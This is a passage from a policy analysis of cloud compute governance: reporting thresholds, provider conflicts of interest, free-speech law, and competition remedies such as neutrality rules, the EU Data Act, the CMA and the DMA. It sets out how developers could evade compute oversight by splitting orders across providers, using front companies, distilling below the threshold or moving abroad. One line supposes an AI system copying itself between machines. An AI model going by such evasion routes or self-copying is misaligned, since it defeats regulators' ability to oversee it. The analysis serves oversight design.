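A customer can also split its order, as the bank depositors did. If Ipê divided its training run equally among four providers, each would see about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and none would have to report it. Training across four clouds is technically difficult, but Ipê could easily move its smaller experiments elsewhere to keep down its total at any one provider.

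Providers could catch some customers who split their computing across several providers by comparing customer lists, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This method wouldn't catch a customer that used a different front company at each provider.

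### Foreign clouds

Some commenters in 2021 warned that foreign customers would leave American clouds to avoid a possible ban. A customer that needs a few servers could leave easily, but one that needs 50,000 advanced chips has far fewer choices, since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Slow or intrusive checks would still give foreign governments and companies another reason to build their own data centres.

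Egan and Heim propose getting other countries to adopt the same rules, starting with Europe and Japan. Banking again provides the model. In 1989, the Group of Seven (G7) countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes common standards and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them. The Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units. Cloud computing has no comparable system. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join, but Egan and Heim expect cooperation to work better.

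### Thresholds that age

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶. If the government lowered the threshold to keep up, the rules would cover a growing number of ordinary companies, because chips are also becoming faster and cheaper.

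Egan and Heim suggest regular reviews that could raise or lower the threshold. It might rise, for example, if society became better at coping with a particular risk. A threshold based on training compute is good at identifying the companies that train the largest models, but no such threshold will catch every model capable enough to be dangerous. For example, a developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, can stay far below 10²⁶ FLOP.

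### Companies that own their data centres

A customer check does nothing when the developer and the provider are the same company. This is largely true of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that together they had about half of the computing power of the five leading American developers in December 2025.

Egan and Heim suggest that large companies monitor and record their own use of computing power above the threshold. Heim and colleagues agree that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. But a company such as Google would then be reporting on itself, with no separate provider whose bills could reveal a false report. To check these reports, the government would need its own inspectors or another source of evidence, such as records of chip purchases and electricity use.

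## Should cloud providers police AI, and what could limit their power?

Governments want cloud providers to check who trains AI models, report what they find and sometimes cut customers off. Providers already do some of this under their own contracts. Researchers, campaigners and providers disagree about whether private companies should have this power, and how to limit it if they do.

### The case for using cloud providers

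Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for giving cloud providers legal duties. Without such duties, regulators depend largely on what AI developers report about themselves, and developers have growing reasons to hide bad results. A provider has its own records because it bills for the chips. Far fewer companies can host the training of a leading model than run a bank, and each large provider serves several developers, so a regulator could learn about many developers from a few companies.

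Providers can also restrict AI use more precisely than controls on chip sales can. Blocking a sale affects everyone who would have used the chips, while a provider can cut off one customer and keep serving the others. Providers can act quickly, too. If an AI system began copying itself from machine to machine, a provider could switch off the machines long before a court heard the case.

Cloud companies already have some legal duties of this kind, such as reporting child sexual abuse material, and some governments make telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' activity. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have a provider keep its records and hand them over to the government only when existing law requires it. They also warn that governments could misuse new reporting duties.

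Their argument is strongest for checking identities and counting chips, where the provider has better evidence than anyone else, and much weaker for judging whether a model is dangerous. A provider that sees 50,000 busy chips doesn't know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The small number of providers makes the scheme practical, but it also makes a mistake more serious, because a large customer that all three hyperscalers refuse has few other places to go.

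### The case against policing from the infrastructure

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that companies that run the internet's underlying infrastructure should generally stay out of decisions about what people say online. In 2022, it and dozens of allied organisations set out this position in a statement called *Protect the Stack*.

One reason is that these companies have blunt tools. A social network can delete one post, but a company that hosts the network may have to take the whole network down. The people who lose the service often have no contract with the company and nobody to complain to. Another reason is that each decision encourages further demands. Cloudflare said in 2022 that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, the number of authoritarian governments asking it to cut off human rights organisations rose sharply, and they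 often quoted its own explanations for dropping the sites.

How well this applies to AI depends on the service. On rented servers, the provider's tools are as blunt as the EFF fears, and when Google Cloud suspended Railway, many innocent businesses went offline. On a managed model platform, the provider can block a single request or a single model, but it also reads the prompts and decides what a customer may ask, which is much closer to judging speech. A rule that only required providers to identify who was renting 50,000 chips would raise privacy questions, but providers wouldn't have to judge anyone's opinions.

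The EFF would instead leave decisions to courts and the services closest to users. This works badly when the service closest to users is the problem, or when its owners live beyond the court's reach.

### The providers' freedom to choose

Cloud providers want to keep the right to choose their customers. AWS's standard contract lets it end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and American law mostly supports such terms. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a company's general right to decide whom it deals with, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Civil rights law sets some limits, such as barring companies from refusing customers because of their race.

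Providers might also argue that a law forcing them to serve someone violates their freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choice of posts for its main feed as expression. A cloud provider has a weaker claim, because few people would mistake the contents of a rented server for AWS's own opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the court upheld a law that denied federal money to universities that didn't give military recruiters equal access, partly because a law school isn't speaking when it hosts a recruiter. Congress could therefore probably require cloud providers to serve all lawful customers, although no court has settled the question.

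This freedom can be useful for safety, because a provider can act before legislators do. Amazon and Microsoft restricted police use of facial recognition through their contracts when no federal law did. But the same freedom lets a provider drop a customer for being a rival or annoying an official, without having to admit the reason.

### Policing a competitor that the provider partly owns

In a hypothetical example, a provider owns 15% of one AI developer, Alder, and none of its rival, Birch. Both developers break the same safety rule, and the usual penalty is a month's suspension. Suspending Alder would cut Alder's value by $20 billion, so the provider would lose $3 billion on its shares. Suspending Birch would send some of Birch's customers to Alder and raise Alder's value by $2 billion, so the provider would gain $300 million. If chips were scarce, the provider could also rent the machines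 Birch had been using to someone else. The provider therefore has a financial reason to be lenient with Alder and strict with Birch.

If the provider also sells its own chatbot, some of Alder's customers might switch to that chatbot during the suspension, which would offset part of the provider's loss on the shares. Outsiders can't easily tell which interest is stronger, so they can't correct for the bias. Even an honest decision can look self-interested, which is one reason Amazon's motives for warning officials about Anthropic's Fable model are still in doubt.

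Monitoring creates a similar problem. To check a safety rule, a provider might ask a developer about the size of its training run, its schedule and its test results, all of which a competing AI laboratory would like to know.

A government could reduce the conflict by writing the rules itself and having an independent body decide whether a developer has broken them. The provider would then only supply records and carry out the decision. This would remove much of the provider's discretion, but also some of the speed that makes providers attractive as enforcers.

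### What American free-speech law covers

The First Amendment's free-speech guarantee binds a private company only in narrow circumstances, which the US Supreme Court described in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). The company must be doing something that has traditionally been the government's job alone, such as running elections, or the government must have compelled it to act or acted jointly with it. Hosting other people's speech isn't traditionally a job for the government alone, so the First Amendment doesn't stop AWS from dropping a customer simply because it dislikes the customer's opinions.

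An official who forces AWS to do so may violate the First Amendment. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also wrote to insurers and banks, urging them to reconsider their ties to such groups.

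All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a speaker and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not threaten those companies to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, the court considered the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Some of the NRA's insurance programmes were illegal, but that didn't excuse the alleged coercion. By the same reasoning, a cloud customer's breach of contract wouldn't excuse an official who threatened the provider.

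Senator Lieberman's office contacted Amazon about WikiLeaks in 2010. Without an explicit threat, this probably counts as persuasion, because a senator can't fine a company or cancel its licence. Defense Secretary Hegseth's statement in 2026 that military suppliers could not do business with Anthropic looks much more like coercion, because he controlled their contracts and named the consequence. The cloud providers ignored him, but a threat can be unlawful even if nobody gives in to it, as a federal appeals court noted in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) when it stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing Visa and Mastercard to drop a classified advertising site. The government could reply that Hegseth was protecting military systems, not punishing Anthropic's opinions.

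The doctrine has serious limits for cloud customers.

- A customer has to prove that the government caused the decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who accused the Biden administration of pressing social networks to remove posts lost because they couldn't link their likely future harm to that pressure.
- Winning damages is hard. After the Supreme Court's decision, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.
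- The doctrine protects speech, and courts haven't settled whether a model's answers count. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.
- Foreign customers outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights.

A formal order under sanctions or export law also raises different questions, mainly about whether the law allows it.

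### Seven ways to limit the providers' power

The table lists the main remedies and the form of leverage each would reduce.

| Remedy | Status in December 2026 | Leverage it reduces | Effect on safety enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve all lawful customers (US) | Proposal | Refusal, conditions, price and priority | Weakens it unless the law allows refusals for safety |
| Separating clouds from AI businesses (US) | Proposal | Price and priority; use of what the provider observes | Probably improves it by removing a conflict of interest |
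| EU Data Act | In force; exit fees end in January 2027 | Refusal and conditions, mainly for deployers | Weakens it slightly, because banned customers can move faster |
| UK commitments on switching | Voluntary; next review in spring 2027 | Conditions and price, mainly for deployers | Little |
| EU gatekeeper rules | Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply | Conditions; use of what the provider observes | Little |
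| European cloud capacity | Plans and early projects | Refusal and observation on behalf of the US government | Depends on European rules |
| Notice, reasons and appeal | EU law requires reasons; US law has no general duty | Refusal | Little, if providers can still act at once in an emergency |

### Regulating clouds like utilities

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes the most far-reaching limits. Ramzanali works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University and belongs to a group of antimonopoly scholars who compare clouds to railways, telephone networks and power companies. By his figures, the top three cloud providers hold about two-thirds of their market, compared with 68% for the top three American home broadband companies, 63% for airlines and 35% for commercial banks.

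Under his neutrality rule, a provider could not discriminate in access, price or quality between similar customers who wanted "lawful and reasonable use" of its services. It would have to publish its policies on refusing service and allocating scarce capacity. It could not put favoured customers first when chips ran short, charge exit fees, use customers' private data to copy their products, or give discounts in return for spending commitments. The ban on these discounts could change the large contracts between clouds and AI developers.

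The neutrality rule would apply most directly to price and priority. Suppose a provider has 100,000 spare chips and three developers each want 60,000. Today it could serve the one in which it owns shares. Under the rule, it would need a reason unrelated to its own interests, such as who asked first. An equal split would give each developer about 33,000 chips, which might be too few for any of their training runs, so fair treatment doesn't solve the shortage.

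A duty to serve could also weaken safety enforcement more than any other remedy in the table. If no law forbids training a dangerous model, a provider that refuses to serve the developer has to argue that the use is unreasonable, and a court might disagree. Congress could avoid this by listing acceptable grounds for refusal, such as a customer's failure to identify its owners or pass a required safety test. Power companies similarly have to serve the public but can disconnect a building with dangerous wiring.

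Ramzanali would also separate ownership of the cloud from ownership of the AI models and applications that depend on it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to sell or spin off their clouds, which could not share staff or directors with their former parents. American law has long used this remedy. A 1906 act, for example, stopped railways from owning the coal mines that competed for space on their trains. To deal with the conflict between Alder and Birch, the separation would have to cover minority shareholdings too.

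The companies would resist. AWS earns 66% of Amazon's profits, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts and some customers avoid renting from a competitor. This is possible, but Amazon's directors could already spin off AWS if they believed shareholders would gain. His plan also exempts computers that a company uses only for itself, so Meta could keep its data centres, and Google might be able to keep the chips it doesn't rent out.

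Some of his proposals would not reduce outside control over AI. He wants Congress to order the Commerce Department to finish its identity checks for foreign cloud customers but leave out the reports on AI training. He also wants the government to designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, which would let it use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supply, to allocate cloud capacity for defence. His proposals would shift some power over developers from cloud providers such as Amazon to the Pentagon.

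Congress has considered similar rules for digital platforms since 2021 but hasn't passed them. Federal regulators probably can't impose them on their own. In January 2025 an appeals court rejected the legal basis for net neutrality, a comparable set of rules for broadband companies.

### The EU Data Act and the end of exit fees

The EU Data Act, whose main rules have applied since September 2025, is meant to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. It gives them the right to switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if a faster one isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching, including for taking data out. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, reports that large providers have already cut these fees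 in response.

If the online shop were in the EU, it would avoid the exit fee and could more easily reject a new condition in its contract. But the Data Act doesn't forbid penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and providers can still pass on their costs to customers who regularly move data between two clouds. Large AI developers gain little, since exit fees were only a small part of what tied them to a provider. Kirkwood also points out that the Act doesn't address the bundles of connected services that keep many customers from leaving.

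Easier switching could help a customer that a provider has banned for abuse, but only slightly, because small customers can already move quickly.

### Voluntary changes in the United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached similar conclusions about the market but has relied on persuasion. Its inquiry, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, each receiving up to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services. The inquiry blamed exit fees, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's practice of charging AWS and Google much more for key business software than it charges customers on its own cloud. Customers that depend on this software therefore pay more if they leave Azure.

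The inquiry group could have imposed a remedy itself, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes, but it recommended that the CMA use new powers over digital markets to investigate Amazon and Microsoft, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary changes. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies agreed to drop exit fees for at least 180 days when a British customer decides to switch any service, to charge less for moving data between clouds, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The board admitted that the effect on customers' choices "remains to be seen".

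Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, replied that voluntary commitments from large technology companies are hard to enforce. Some critics also distrusted the CMA because its chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, although he took no part in the decision.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun to connect their data centres, starting with links to Google's. Customers still had trouble managing logins across several clouds and moving systems between them. In November the CMA asked software developers about both problems, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The CMA has not yet published evidence that more customers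 are switching.

The CMA is taking a harder line on Microsoft's business software. It has proposed a designation that would let it impose binding rules, for example on what Microsoft charges rival clouds and whether customers can choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Binding rules like these would reduce Microsoft's power over prices and bundles but wouldn't stop it from suspending a customer for abuse.

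### Amazon and Microsoft as EU gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be designated. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that the two are the EU's largest cloud providers, that their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave, and that their AI investments reinforce this dependence. Google Cloud isn't covered.

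The DMA normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud providers had stayed below these thresholds because they sell mostly to companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission bypassed the thresholds with a year-long investigation of how much businesses depend on the two services.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, identifies two useful duties. A gatekeeper can't restrict users from switching between software and services that they reach through its platform, and it has to let users move their data continuously and in real time. Under the second duty, a deployer could keep an up-to-date copy of its data on another cloud, so it would lose much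 less if its provider suspended it.

The DMA also bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business customers by using the private data they generate on its platform. This could stop Amazon from improving its own models with what it sees of a developer's work on AWS. It wouldn't stop Amazon from watching for abuse or reporting a crime.

The EU wrote few of the Digital Markets Act's (DMA) provisions with cloud providers in mind. The duty to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so AWS and Azure can still choose their customers. The European Commission is still investigating whether the DMA suits cloud computing.

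### European clouds

Switching from AWS to Azure doesn't protect a European customer from the US government. But European organisations have few local choices, since European companies held only 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2024.

In April 2025 the European Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan also proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, the five sites together would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, less than OpenAI was using in December 2025. That would be enough to support several serious European developers, but not to replace the American clouds.

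European ownership would reduce the American government's ability to use a cloud provider to cut off a customer or obtain its data. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" clouds with European data centres and staff, but both companies remain subject to American law. A European-owned provider would still depend on Nvidia's chips, and since November 2026 American export rules have limited which customers foreign data centres can serve with those chips. European governments would also gain leverage over local providers.

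In *Cloudbusting*, Brackett (2025) argues that governments should ask for features that verifiably make customers more secure, instead of starting with rules about where a cloud is located, because attackers exploit weaknesses wherever the servers are. This is good advice for protecting against hackers, but it doesn't help much with sanctions, since a perfectly secure American cloud would still have to drop a sanctioned customer.

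The effect on safety is equally mixed. A European cloud could shelter a court from political sanctions, but it could also accept a reckless developer that every American provider had refused. Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential because developers could otherwise escape oversight by moving abroad.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Procedural rules would leave a provider free to suspend a customer but would make arbitrary or mistaken decisions easier to correct. One model is the Santa Clara Principles, which digital rights groups and academics drafted in 2018 for social networks. Under these principles, companies should publish how often they remove content and accounts, tell each affected user why, and offer an appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the decision.

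The EU's Digital Services Act already requires part of this from cloud providers. A company that hosts customers' data must give a clear statement of reasons when it suspends a customer because the customer's content is illegal or breaks its terms. It must set out the facts it relied on, say whether it used automated tools and explain how the customer can challenge the decision. Only online platforms such as social networks must run an internal appeals system, so a cloud customer may have to go to court. It is also unclear whether a training run counts as content.

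Advance notice is the hardest part to reconcile with safety. If a provider had to wait 14 days before suspending a customer with 50,000 H100s, the customer could do another 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training at 40% of peak speed, nearly a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A thief could also use those 14 days to copy a stolen model.

A better rule would let the provider act immediately in an emergency but require it to keep the customer's data, explain its decision and review that decision quickly. For the online shop that lost $200,000 during a week's mistaken suspension, a review within two days would have cut the loss to about $57,000. Quick reviews would be especially useful if providers relied on software to detect forbidden training, because the software could produce many false alarms.

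Providers sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since a full explanation could teach an abuser how to avoid detection. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence. The provider could also tell the customer whether an official had asked for the suspension, unless a court had ordered secrecy. A customer that suspected coercion would then have evidence to take to court. The customer would need a court because an appeal within the company can't overturn a government order, and only a court can decide whether the order was lawful.
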